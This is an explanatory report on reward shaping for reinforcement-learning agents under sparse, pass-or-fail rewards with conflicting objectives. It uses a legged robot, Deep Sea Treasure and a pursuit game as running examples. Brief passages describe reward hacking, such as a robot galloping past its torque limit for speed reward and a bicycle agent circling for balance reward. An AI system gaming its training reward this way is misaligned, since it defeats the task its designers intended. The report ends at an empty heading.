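# Reward shaping for conflicting objectives when reward is extremely sparse

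## Sparse rewards, shaping terms and multiple objectives

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trial and error from a numerical signal called the reward. In many tasks, the reward that defines success comes too rarely to learn from. Reward shaping adds rewards for things that designers expect to help, such as moving in the right direction, trying something new or saving energy. Each added reward needs a weight, and the added rewards often conflict with one another or with the task itself.

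### States, policies and returns

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Multi-Objective Human Heuristics* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that this report uses throughout. A four-legged robot has to cover 2 metres within 10 seconds while keeping the torque in its joints (the twisting force of the motors) below 45 newton-metres (Nm). It is easy to check afterwards whether an attempt met all three conditions, but much harder to learn from that check.

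At each moment the robot is in some *state*: its position, the angles and speeds of its joints, the time left. It takes an *action*, in this case a set of motor commands, and the world moves to a new state. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One attempt from start to finish is an *episode*, which for this robot lasts 10 seconds, or 500 actions if the controller issues fifty a second. After each action the agent receives a reward, which may be zero. The *return* is the sum of these rewards,

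G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *value* of a state is the average return from that state onwards if the agent keeps to its policy, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on this measure.

Policy-gradient methods, the family behind most of the robot experiments in this field, run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record how much reward followed each action. They then adjust the policy's parameters so that the log-probability of each action rises in proportion to the reward that came after it. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its Spinning Up tutorial, writes the direction of the adjustment as

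g = average over episodes of Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Ĝₜ

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in state sₜ, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and Ĝₜ is the sum of rewards from step t to the end. REINFORCE is the classical algorithm of this kind. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, counts a later relative, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), among the most widely used for controlling robots and virtual characters.

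If no episode in the batch earns any reward, every Ĝₜ is zero, and so is the adjustment. Most implementations subtract an estimate of the state's value from Ĝₜ to reduce noise, but once that estimate has settled at zero, the adjustment is still zero.

### Sparse and extremely sparse reward

The *task reward* defines success, and people judge the finished policy by it. It is *sparse* when it is zero at almost every step, and *extremely sparse* when it comes at most once, at the end of an episode. The robot's task reward is extremely sparse. It is 1 after ten seconds if the attempt met every condition, and 0 otherwise. Researchers often define sparse rewards similarly. *FlashRFCL* (2026), for instance, gives a reward of 1 when the next state is a success and 0 otherwise, and relies on recorded demonstrations to get the agent to its first successes.

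Without such help, the first success has to come from random exploration. *Refined Policy Distillation* (2025) compares training methods on six simulated manipulation tasks that give a reward only at the end of the episode. Plain PPO failed completely on most of them, even with the discount factor raised from 0.8 to 0.99 so that the final reward would still affect the early steps. At the first of the legged robot's 500 actions, a final reward of 1 is discounted to about 0.0066 at γ = 0.99 and to less than 10⁻⁴⁸ at γ = 0.8.

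An agent learns little from a pass-or-fail reward when it rarely passes. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a video-generating model earned 1 for solving a puzzle correctly and 0 for anything else. Its success rate on mazes rose from 66.1 to 72.9 per cent over 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a puzzle of joining coloured dots with lines that must not cross, it started at 2.4 per cent and finished at 2.5. The training method compares several attempts at the same puzzle, and when they all fail, the reward doesn't distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

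Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, measure sparsity by reward density, the share of possible transitions between states that give more than the base reward, which is usually zero. They show that density is a poor measure of difficulty. In a small maze with 101 transitions, 3 of them rewarded, they disabled up to four unrewarded transitions. Density rose from 3/101 to 3/97, but an agent moving at random reached the exit less often, because the disabled transitions had made the exit easier to reach by chance.

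Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, split the idea differently. Reward is spatially sparse when few actions pay, and temporally sparse when payment comes only after a long run of actions. The legged robot faces both, since few gaits are fast and gentle enough and the verdict waits until the tenth second. In their mathematical model an agent picks a series of velocities and earns a reward for ending near a target, less a charge for effort. When the agent starts far from the target, the time it needs to learn grows roughly as

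exp(βd²/2) / d²

where d is the distance between the target and the place where the untrained agent ends up on average, and β is larger for a smaller target and for a less exploratory agent. With β = 1, increasing d from 3 to 5 lengthens learning about a thousandfold. Extra spatial dimensions also lengthen it exponentially. Extra time steps hardly matter: the agent learns to reach the target first and straightens its path afterwards.

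The finding about time steps deserves some caution because the model follows the average update and so has no sampling noise. A real agent has to work out from a limited number of noisy episodes which of its 500 actions contributed to the reward. The model also has separate parameters for each time step, which Vastola and Rajan call unrealistic but necessary for solving the equations. The finding that small, distant targets are exponentially harder to learn seems more robust, since noise is unlikely to make them easier to find.

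### The shaped reward

Shaping tries to get around the wait for a first success by paying the agent for other things along the way. The agent trains on a *shaped reward*,

r + w₁f₁ + … + wₙfₙ

in which r is the task reward, each f is a *shaping term* and each w is the *weight* on that term. As Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses, r alone remains the standard of evaluation. The sum is only a training aid. Giving r a weight of 1 loses nothing, because multiplying the whole expression by a positive constant does not change which policies are best.

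Shaping terms come in three kinds. A *heuristic term* rewards what the designer guesses is progress; for the robot, the natural choice is forward speed at each step. An *exploration bonus* rewards reaching unfamiliar states, such as a crouch or a stride that the robot has rarely tried. The simplest version counts visits to each state and gives a smaller bonus as the count goes up. A *penalty* is a negative reward for something unwanted, such as the squared torque in the joints.

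Such terms can make a large difference, and their timing matters too. Molinghen and Lenaerts also used a grid world where agents must block laser beams for one another to reach the exit, but earn nothing for crossing a beam. When they added a reward for each agent's first crossing, the agents learned a good policy far sooner. Delaying that reward by even a few steps led to worse policies, and longer delays made them worse still. They made the extra reward potential-based, which guarantees that it cannot change which policies are optimal. Most heuristic terms, bonuses and penalties lack this guarantee, so their weights matter a great deal.

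It is hard to judge how much a term contributes to the reward from its weight alone. For one simulated four-legged robot, Xie and colleagues list nine terms with weights taken from the simulator's code. The term for matching the commanded horizontal velocity has a weight of 1.5, the penalty for squared joint torque 0.0002, and the penalty for squared joint acceleration 0.00000025. Despite its small weight, the torque penalty can be large. If twelve joints each apply 20 Nm, the squared torques sum to 4,800, so the penalty is 0.96 at every step, compared with a maximum reward of 1.5 for perfect velocity matching.

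The forward-speed term can also outweigh the task reward. Suppose it has a weight of 1 and gives a reward equal to the robot's speed in metres per second, fifty times a second. Without discounting, this adds up to 50 per metre, or 100 over the required 2 metres, while success adds only 1.

Designers mostly settle these trade-offs by hand. They choose weights, train a policy, watch what it does and then adjust the weights. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) calls this a "semi-blind manual process" because it tries only a few of the possible weightings. Xie and colleagues, citing a 2023 study by Booth and others, report that more than 90 per cent of practitioners put substantial effort into adjusting reward functions.

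### Several objectives at once

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a *vector-valued reward*, a list with one number per objective, so a policy also has one value per objective. One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. For a policy on the front, any gain on one objective means a loss on at least one other. Here are three invented policies for the robot, with distance and peak torque as the two objectives.

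| Policy | Distance in 10 s (more is better) | Peak torque (less is better) | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallop | 2.6 m | 58 Nm | 0 |
| Walk | 2.1 m | 42 Nm | 1 |
| Limp | 1.7 m | 47 Nm | 0 |

The walk dominates the limp because it is both faster and gentler. Neither the gallop nor the walk dominates the other, so both are on the front. The two columns of measurements don't determine which is better, so someone has to add a preference. The most common way is *linear scalarisation*, which combines the objectives into one number with a weighted sum. The shaped reward is a weighted sum of this kind.

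If the speed term from above stays at 50 per metre and the robot is penalised w for each newton-metre of peak torque, once, at the end of the episode, the gallop scores 130 − 58w and the walk 106 − 42w, including the task reward. The gallop scores highest when w is below 1.5. Lying still covers no distance and uses no torque, so it scores 0 and beats the walk once w passes about 2.5. The best-scoring policy succeeds at the task only when w is between those two figures. Changing w within that range does not affect which policy scores highest, but a small step across either edge replaces the walk with a quite different behaviour. Hayes and colleagues warn more generally that doubling the weight on an objective need not double what the agent achieves on it.

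The weights serve different purposes in multi-objective problems and in reward shaping. In Hayes and colleagues' water reservoir example, power generation, irrigation and flood safety all matter in their own right, and a government may reasonably want to see the whole Pareto front before choosing a point on it. The robot's speed doesn't matter in itself. The task reward specifies the desired walk, and the other terms are there to help the agent find it. Xie and colleagues likewise distinguish their aim, finding weights that raise the success rate, from recovering a Pareto front.

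*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the training reward while failing at the intended task. The gallop at w = 1 is a clear example. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition, under which a training reward is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. This condition is easily met, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that it doesn't determine whether training will end at a bad policy. For example, the robot might never discover galloping.

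A reader can calculate the right range for w from the invented table because it lists the outcomes. A designer doesn't know the outcomes in advance and needs a full training run to evaluate each candidate weighting, whether a person chooses it or an automatic outer loop does, as in bi-level optimisation. Distance and torque are available at every step of those runs, but only the task reward can show where the right range lies, and an untrained robot may go through thousands of episodes without earning it. The designer may therefore have to set the weights with almost no reliable feedback.

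## What counts as a conflict between objectives

Researchers use the word *conflict* for four different situations, and a designer has to know which one applies before choosing weights. In the first, the designer wants two things, but no policy can fully achieve both. In the second, there is only one task, but two heuristic terms push the policy in different directions. In the third, a shaping term works against the task reward. In the fourth, two objectives appear to conflict, but nearly the same policies are best for both.

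### Four situations under one name

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes a self-driving taxi that runs between an airport and a university and has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Once training has brought the taxi to the Pareto front, these goals conflict, and only somebody's preference about how much energy to use to save a minute can resolve the conflict.

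In the pursuit game, two predators on a 20-by-20 grid have to catch a prey that mostly runs away from them, and the task reward is 1 for a capture and 0 otherwise. One plausible heuristic term rewards a predator for getting closer to the prey. Another rewards it for keeping its distance from the other predator, since spreading out cuts off escape routes. When both predators close in, they also approach each other, so the same step raises one term and lowers the other. Asking the designer for a preference between the two distances would be pointless, because they matter only as means to a capture, and the best mixture is the one that leads to captures soonest.

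A shaping term that opposes the task can make the wrong policy score highest. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) recounts how Randløv and Alstrøm met this problem when they trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. The agent received extra reward for staying balanced, and it learned that circling forever earned more than reaching the goal. In such cases, the designer should repair the term or reduce its weight. The weight often determines whether a term opposes the task. For example, the legged robot's speed reward is useful guidance until it grows large enough to make galloping score higher than walking.

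The last case is traffic light scheduling. Engineers judge a schedule by the average delay per car and by throughput, the number of cars that get through. Schedules that do well on one measure also do well on the other, even though the two have different units and sound like separate goals.

### Objectives that share their solutions

Brys, Nowé and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Multiple Correlated Reward and Shaping Signals by Measuring Confidence*, give this last situation a formal definition. For each objective o, the designer names a tolerance εₒ, the largest difference on that objective that doesn't matter to her. Let uₒ(s) be the score of solution s on objective o, and let S\* contain every solution that comes within εₒ of the best possible score on at least one objective. The problem is *correlated* if, for every objective o,

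max of uₒ over S\* − min of uₒ over S\* ≤ εₒ

When objectives are correlated, any solution that is nearly best on one is also nearly best on the others. Suppose the shortest possible delay is 38 seconds and every schedule with near-best throughput has a delay of 38 to 39 seconds. The objectives are correlated for a designer who tolerates two seconds of extra delay, but not for one who tolerates only half a second.

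The definition covers only the best solutions. Brys and Nowé (2014) acknowledge this in *Reinforcement Learning on Multiple Correlated Signals* and call for a characterisation that covers all solutions. This matters because an untrained agent is far from S\*, and two objectives with the same best policy can still reward opposite changes to a bad one.

Few practical problems have objectives as closely correlated as those in traffic light control, but Brys and colleagues argue that any single-objective problcan be turned into a correlated multi-objective one. The designer copies the task reward several times and adds a different potential-based term to each copy. Each term is the discounted change in a score assigned to each state. Because these terms cannot change which policies are optimal, the problem counts as correlated even with every tolerance set to zero. The benefit comes from having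 several hints, each of which may be reliable in a different part of the task, rather than from the copying itself.

To combine the hints, the agent keeps a separate estimate of each action's value for every objective. Before each move, it finds the objective whose estimates differ most clearly between the available actions and acts on that objective alone. This comparison needs several numbers per action, which Brys and colleagues get from tile coding, a way of approximating values with several overlapping grids. In the pursuit game, each of 32 grids contributes one learned number for the current state and action, and the sum of these numbers is the value estimate. For each objective, a paired t-test measures how consistently the numbers for one action differ from those for another, and the agent uses the objective with the smallest p-value. Multiplying an objective by ten doesn't change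 the test result, so the method needs no weights.

In 100 simulated runs of a traffic network with four junctions, agents that learned from delay alone ended with an average delay of 38.9 seconds, and agents that learned from throughput alone ended with 55.3 seconds. A weighted sum with tuned weights reached 38.8 seconds and the confidence method 38.6. That difference is well within the margins of error, though the confidence method learned slightly faster. The poor result for throughput shows that objectives can share an optimum and still differ in how well agents learn from them. Oddly, the confidence method relied on throughput for more than 70 per cent of its decisions, mostly when the longer queue had the green light.

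The pursuit game is closer to the sparse-reward problem. Brys and colleagues used three shaping terms: proximity to the prey, separation between the predators, and the angle between the predators as seen from the prey, which is largest when they stand on opposite sides of it. They ran every variant 1,000 times for 1,000 episodes with the terms scaled to a similar size, then did the same with the raw values.

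| Training signal | Final steps to capture, scaled terms | Final steps to capture, raw terms |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 117 | 117 |
| With proximity | 90 | 452 |
| With angle | 110 | 111 |
| With separation | 102 | 1,257 |
| With a weighted sum of all three | 94 | 103 |
| Confidence method | 88 | 88 |

With scaled terms, the confidence method's final lead over proximity alone is too small to be meaningful, since each figure has a margin of about two steps. It learned faster, however, needing 125,668 steps over all of training, compared with 131,136 for proximity and 211,637 without shaping. The confidence method helps most with the raw terms. The raw distances run to nearly 40, compared with 1 for a capture, and the separation term made the predators more than ten times slower than they were without shaping.

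That figure is consistent with the guarantee for potential-based terms, which concerns only which policies are optimal. An agent with 1,000 episodes may not get near those policies. The guarantee is weaker with two learners. The terms preserve the equilibria, the pairs of policies that neither predator can improve on alone, but may change which equilibrium the predators reach.

The confidence method resolved the conflict between proximity and separation by choosing the shaping according to where the predators and prey were. It mostly used proximity when the prey was far away, separation at middle distances and the angle close up, especially when both predators stood on the same side. A fixed weighted sum cannot make this switch, and even with tuned weights it did no better than proximity alone. However, the t-test measures whether the estimates for different actions differ consistently, not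 whether they are correct. The predators also learned to catch the prey without shaping, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work in a task where the first success almost never comes.

### Which penalties may fade out

The distinction between a goal and an aid matters most for penalties, where the two look the same in the training code. If a penalty only helps the agent learn, the designer can reduce its weight to zero once the agent earns the task reward reliably, and keeping it could prevent the agent from reaching the best policy. If the penalty stands for something the designer wants, fading it out changes the goal, and further training may bring back the behavior it suppressed.

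A penalty is usually just an aid to learning the task if the designer would accept a policy that earns the full task reward but ignores the penalty. If she would reject that policy, the penalty usually represents a goal that the task reward leaves out.

Whether the legged robot's torque penalty represents a second goal depends on what the designer wants. A robot that stamps loudly over its 2 metres with a peak torque of 44 Nm still passes the test, and a designer who doesn't mind the stamping can let the penalty fade. But if she wants a quiet, gentle gait, she has a second goal that the pass-or-fail reward can't measure, because it treats all passing gaits below the 45 Nm limit the same. She must then either keep the penalty or change the task reward.

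Above 45 Nm, whether the penalty can fade depends on whether the task reward accounts for the limit. The robot gets no task reward for an attempt that exceeds the limit, so the penalty can fade, provided that the robot succeeds often enough for this rule to shape its behaviour. If the task reward measured only distance, the penalty would have to stay, because nothing else in training would reflect the limit.

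The usual penalty on squared torque is a poor way to enforce the 45 Nm joint limit. One joint at 60 Nm and eleven at about 10.4 Nm incur the same penalty as twelve joints at 20 Nm, although the 60 Nm joint is far over the limit. Two separate terms make more sense. The first is zero up to 45 Nm and rises steeply above it, and it should stay unless the task reward already enforces the limit. The second is a mild penalty on squared torque, which the designer can phase out unless gentleness is a goal in itself.

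Some designers may want a limit that no gain in speed can justify breaking. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a plan worse than every safe plan. They prove that no single-number reward can express this preference. It requires a two-part reward, with the second part used only to decide between equally safe policies. This order is called *lexicographic* because it works like alphabetical order. On reflection, few people would want it for a torque limit. Any gait carries some small chance of a stumble that overloads a joint, and lying still carries none, so strict priority would keep the robot lying still. Most designers probably want something closer to a cap on how often overloads happen.

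### What a weighted sum cannot select

In a real conflict between objectives, a designer may know exactly which compromise she wants but find no weights that produce it. The standard illustration is Deep Sea Treasure, a grid world with 10 rows and 11 columns. A submarine starts in the top left corner and moves one square at a time. Each move reduces the time objective by 1, and the episode ends when the submarine reaches one of ten treasures. The more valuable treasures are further away. Mannion and colleagues list the ten outcomes on the Pareto front as pairs of time and treasure, from (−1, 1) to (−19, 124). The table compares each treasure's value with the value on a straight line between those two extremes at the same number of moves.

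| Moves | Treasure | Height of the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 3 | 28.3 |
| 7 | 5 | 42.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 48.8 |
| 9 | 16 | 55.7 |
| 13 | 24 | 83.0 |
| 14 | 50 | 89.8 |
| 17 | 74 | 110.3 |
| 19 | 124 | 124.0 |

All eight outcomes in the middle lie below the line, so none of them can be best for an agent that maximises the treasure's value minus c for each move, whatever the value of c. Every point on the line is a weighted average of the two ends, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores and can't exceed the better one. An outcome below the line has less treasure than the point directly above it for the same number of moves, so it scores less. At c = 6.83, the two ends tie at about −5.8, while the nine-move policy scores about −45.5. With a smaller c the far treasure scores best, and with a larger c the near one does.

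Mannion and colleagues confirmed this with scalarised Q-learning, which learns action values from a weighted sum of the rewards. They tried 100 weightings, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and found only the two extreme policies. Potential-based shaping did not change which policies the agent ended with. The shape of the front causes the failure. When they raised the values of the middle treasures so that the front bulged outwards, the same algorithm found all ten policies.

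They also report the *hypervolume*, the area of outcomes that the policies dominate, measured from a reference point of 25 moves and no treasure. The two policies reach 762, which is 66 per cent of the 1,155 reached by the full front of ten. The policy that collects the far treasure reaches 744 alone. A set of policies can therefore have a fairly high hypervolume even if it lacks every compromise between the two extremes.

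Whether the loss matters depends on whether the designer cares about the long-run average or about each dive. A submarine that took the near treasure on five of every nine dives and the far one on the other four would average nine moves and 55.7 treasure per dive, much more than the 16 from the nine-move policy. If only the average counts, there is no reason to use the nine-move policy. But if the submarine has only enough air for ten moves, every dive to the far treasure is fatal, so the average is irrelevant.

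Other methods can reach the middle of the front. *Scalarized multi-objective reinforcement learning* proposes the Chebyshev function, which scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point instead of by a weighted sum. With an ideal of one move and 124 treasure, the nine-move policy falls short by 8 moves and 108 treasure. If each unit of treasure counts for 0.074 of a move, its larger shortfall is 8, and every other policy on the front does worse. However, the maximum of two totals can't be split into a reward for each step, which ordinary Q-learning needs. Pareto Q-learning (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014) avoids scalarising during learning and finds the entire front, whatever its shape, provided that the agent tries every action in every state often enough, which is hard when reward is rare and the state space is large.

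Cassimon, Eyckerman and Mercelis (2021), in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem*, consider the benchmark quite basic and not always representative of practical problems, but its geometry carries over to shaped rewards. Suppose that the legged robot's gallop covered 3.2 metres instead of 2.6 at 58 Nm. With the same speed reward and torque charge w as before, the gallop's score rises to 160 − 58w, while the walk's stays at 106 − 42w. The walk scores higher than the gallop only when w is above about 3.4, but it then scores lower than lying still, so no w selects it. Raising the task reward from 1 to more than about 11 creates a range of w in which the walk scores highest. This remedy isn't available for Deep Sea Treasure, which has no separate measure of success, and it doesn't help a robot that has not yet succeeded.

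### The dispute over scalar reward

These difficulties bear on an older argument about whether one number can express every goal. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make the separate claim that the abilities we call intelligence can arise from maximising one such reward in a rich environment. They write that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", along with other trade-offs and attitudes to risk. They regard multi-objective learning as a special case and expect a solution to the general problem to cover it.

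Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that scalar reward is a special case of vector reward, since a single reward is a vector of length one. They object that linear weights miss solutions in the concave parts of a Pareto front, and that no scalar can represent a lexicographic order. They also argue that several separate rewards are usually easier to specify than one number that captures everything, and that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when priorities change.

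The objection about concave Pareto fronts applies only to weighted sums, not to every scalar reward. For the submarine with air for ten moves, a scalar reward could equal the treasure's value if the submarine arrives within ten moves and zero otherwise. If the agent can observe how many moves it has made, the nine-move policy is the best one under that reward. Lexicographic preferences are an exception, though perhaps rare in practice.

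Bowling and colleagues identify the exact conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds. One of their five axioms is *independence*, which requires that a preference between two outcomes survive when each is mixed in the same proportion with the same third outcome. A limit on an average can violate this axiom. Suppose the robot with the original gallop and walk must go as far as possible while its peak torque averages no more than 45 Nm over many attempts. The walk is preferable because it meets the limit at 42 Nm, while the gallop exceeds it at 58. If the robot instead lies still on half of its attempts, both gaits meet the limit, with averages of 21 Nm for the walk and 29 for the gallop. The mixture with the gallop goes further, so the preference reverses. No scalar reward maximised in expectation can produce this reversal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under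 Evolutionary Light* (2025) adds that the optimal policy for such a goal may have to be randomised, whereas a scalar objective always has a deterministic optimum. For this robot, the best choice among the three behaviours is to gallop on 3 attempts in 16 and walk on the rest. The same paper accepts that having several drives does not by itself refute the reward hypothesis, because a fixed function can combine them into one number.

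The robot's actual limit applies to every attempt, and a scalar task reward of 1 or 0 is enough to specify the goal. The argument about adapting to new priorities is stronger here. If the limit dropped to 40 Nm, an agent that had recorded only passes and failures could not tell which of its old successes still counted. An agent that had recorded distance and torque separately could look them up. It would also have learned something from an attempt that covered 1.9 metres at 39 Nm, which earns the same task reward as lying still.

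## Why rare reward makes a conflict hard to settle

With a pass-or-fail reward, the legged robot has nothing to learn from before its first pass, and little evidence afterwards about why other attempts failed. The designer has just as little evidence for deciding how to weigh speed against torque.

### Waiting for the first success

Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two options, and the agent succeeds only if it gets all 20 right. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in 1.05 million (2²⁰) episodes. It has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding within 727,000 episodes and a 95 per cent chance within 3.1 million. Until the first success, the task reward contributes nothing to the policy gradient, so any change in the policy comes from the shaping terms or from noise.

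The all-or-nothing reward contributes more to the wait than its delay does. If the agent immediately earned a point for each correct choice, one episode would reveal all 20 answers, because any choice that earned nothing must be wrong. If it received only the total at the end, it could change one choice at a time and compare totals, which takes at most 21 episodes. If it learns only whether it passed or failed, even an agent that never repeats a failed combination needs about 524,000 episodes on average.

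Careful analysis of old attempts can't avoid this cost in general. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes. They construct tasks in which all H steps must go right, and prove that after n episodes any method's expected shortfall from the best success rate is, in the worst case, at least

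¼ (1 − n · 2^(1−H))

For H = 20, getting the shortfall below one eighth takes more than 262,000 episodes. The difficulty comes entirely from the labels, since actions have predictable effects in these tasks and the recordings include the right action at every step often enough.

Language models have the same problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because every attempt failed. It recommends using an easier task, increasing the difficulty gradually, and checking before training starts that attempts at the same task don't all get the same result.

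### Several conditions at once

A task can be hard to pass even if each of its conditions is fairly easy to meet. If an untrained agent meets each of three conditions in one in ten attempts, and the conditions are independent, it meets all three once in 1,000 attempts. For every full success, about 270 attempts meet one or two of the conditions and receive no reward.

Conflict makes success rarer still. Suppose two of the conditions are speed and low torque, and only 2 per cent of the fast attempts also use low torque, instead of 10 per cent. The agent then meets all three conditions once in 5,000 attempts. Conditions that support each other make success more common, and in the best case the agent would meet all three in one attempt out of ten.

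The designer could give a third of a point for each condition met. This would end the wait for reward, but it would also bring back the problem of weights. An agent that always meets two conditions and never the third would average 0.67 points per attempt. An agent that meets all three in 60 per cent of its attempts and none in the rest would average only 0.60, although it is the only one of the two that ever succeeds.

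### One verdict for a whole episode

When an attempt at a task with three conditions fails, seven of the eight possible combinations of met and missed conditions could explain it. For the robot, the mistake could also be in any of 500 actions. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the result of an attempt provides about 0.011 bits of information on average. The agent therefore needs almost 90 attempts to gain one bit, the amount it would get from a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

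Credit assignment means working out which actions deserve the credit or blame. Ren and Xie calculate how many episodes this requires in ordinary tasks, where the goal is to maximize the sum of rewards over H steps. If the data contain only a noisy total for each episode, the number grows as H⁴/ε², where ε is the tolerated shortfall in total reward. They compare this with H³/ε² from earlier work on data with a reward label at every step. The two rates differ by a factor of H, which is 500 for an episode of 500 actions. These are worst-case growth rates, so they don't predict how long a particular robot will take.

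Sparse reward can make even short tasks hard to learn. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study agents that gather their own data and receive one reward per episode. The number of episodes their algorithm needs grows only polynomially with episode length, provided that the task's states are not too diverse and the learner's models can represent the true rewards and values. However, they also construct a two-step task with known dynamics in which the reward depends on d features. Learning it from a single reward at the end takes a number of episodes exponential in d, while d²/ε² episodes are enough with a reward at each step.

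Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) prove a more hopeful result for pass-or-fail feedback in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*. An agent can learn efficiently from one binary label per episode if the labels follow a parametric model, a formula of known form with unknown parameters. Such a model helps most when better attempts pass somewhat more often than worse ones, but the robot's limits are abrupt, so an attempt that peaks at 46 Nm fails as surely as one that peaks at 90 Nm.

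### Dense terms crowd out the rare one

A dense term gives the agent something to learn from while the task reward is absent, but it may also determine almost every update. Suppose the distance the untrained robot covers typically varies by 0.1 metres between attempts. At 50 points per metre, the speed reward varies by 5 points. A task reward of 1, earned once in 1,000 attempts, has a standard deviation of only 0.03. Multiplying the task reward by about 160 would make the two variations equal, but the robot would still earn those 160 points only rarely, and many batches of episodes would contain no task reward.

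*PRISM* (van der Knaap, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to reconstruct delayed rewards. An experiment in the paper shows how much an objective can lose when its reward arrives late. It uses four simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator: a hopper, a two-legged walker, a half-cheetah and a swimmer. Each robot has to balance forward motion against control cost, a penalty for using its motors, and the hopper has a third objective. The training algorithm, CAPQL, produces one network that can act on any weighting of the objectives.

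The experiments made the reward for forward motion sparse by withholding it and releasing the accumulated amount at each step with a fixed probability. In the extreme case, the probability was zero and the whole sum arrived at the end of the episode. The other objectives still gave rewards at every step. The table compares results for the extreme case and for fully dense rewards, averaged over 10 trials. Expected utility is the best weighted score that any of the learned policies achieves, averaged over many weightings.

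| Robot | Hypervolume, dense | Hypervolume, forward reward delayed | Change | Expected utility, dense | Expected utility, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 13.0 million | 8.4 million | −35% | 129.0 | 97.6 |
| Walker | 42,100 | 33,400 | −21% | 107.6 | 82.1 |
| Half-cheetah | 17,000 | 9,700 | −43% | 81.3 | −1.5 |
| Swimmer | 12,100 | 10,900 | −10% | 9.4 | 4.1 |

Van der Knaap and colleagues describe the losses as 20 to 40 per cent, though the swimmer's loss was below that range, and conclude that agents neglect the sparse objective in favour of the dense ones. The percentages understate the damage because hypervolume is measured from a reference point of −100 on each objective. A half-cheetah that never moves scores zero on both objectives, so its hypervolume is already 100 × 100 = 10,000. Training with the forward reward delayed produced a hypervolume slightly below that. The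 swimmer lost more than half of its gain over lying still.

They also reversed the arrangement, delaying the control cost and rewarding forward motion at every step. The half-cheetah's hypervolume fell to zero because it used an enormous amount of energy to gain speed. The other three lost 8 to 25 per cent of theirs. The neglect therefore affects whichever objective is delayed, whether it is a reward or a penalty.

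Competition between objectives may not explain the whole loss, since a delayed reward is harder to learn from even when it is the only objective. The test was also milder than a pass-or-fail task, because the delayed sum arrived in every episode and was larger when the robot had gone further.

### Ranking weights by a few lucky successes

If every weighting of the shaping terms scores zero, the task reward can't favour any of them. A few successes don't help much either.

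Suppose weighting A produces a policy that succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts and weighting B one that succeeds in 1 per cent. The designer tests each policy on 100 episodes. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, so the chance of k successes at a success rate p is

C(100, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k episodes out of 100. Comparing the two distributions gives these chances:

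| Result of the test | Chance |
|---|---|
| A has more successes | 61% |
| A and B tie | 21% |
| B has more successes | 18% |

If policy A succeeds in 2 per cent of episodes and policy B in 1 per cent, a test of 100 episodes each puts A ahead only about three times in five. Ranking them correctly 95 per cent of the time takes about 800 test episodes for each policy. At success rates of 0.2 and 0.1 per cent, it takes about 8,000. With 100 episodes each at these lower rates, both policies score zero 74 per cent of the time.

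A designer who tries many weightings is more likely to pick a winner by luck. If 20 weightings all have a true success rate of 1 per cent and each is tested on 100 episodes, about seven will record no successes, and there is an 81 per cent chance that at least one will record three or more. The designer may then conclude that this weighting succeeds at least three times as often as it really does.

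More test episodes can't remove the random variation between training runs. A weighting that produces a working policy in three training runs out of ten has a 70 per cent chance of failing in a single run and a 17 per cent chance of failing in all of five runs. An automatic outer loop is subject to the same noise. Xie and colleagues found that sparse task criteria give only a weak gradient for adjusting the weights. They add that a poor starting weight can lead the policy to a bad solution that gives the outer loop no useful direction.

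Failed policies are hard to rank by how close they came to success when they miss different targets. Suppose the task is to cover at least 2 metres using no more than 45 Nm of torque. One policy covers 1.9 metres at 40 Nm, so it falls 0.1 metres short. Another covers 2.1 metres at 47 Nm, so it exceeds the torque limit by 2 Nm. To decide which is closer to success, the designer has to say how much torque a tenth of a metre is worth, which is the trade-off she was trying to find.

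### When a hint reduces the number of samples

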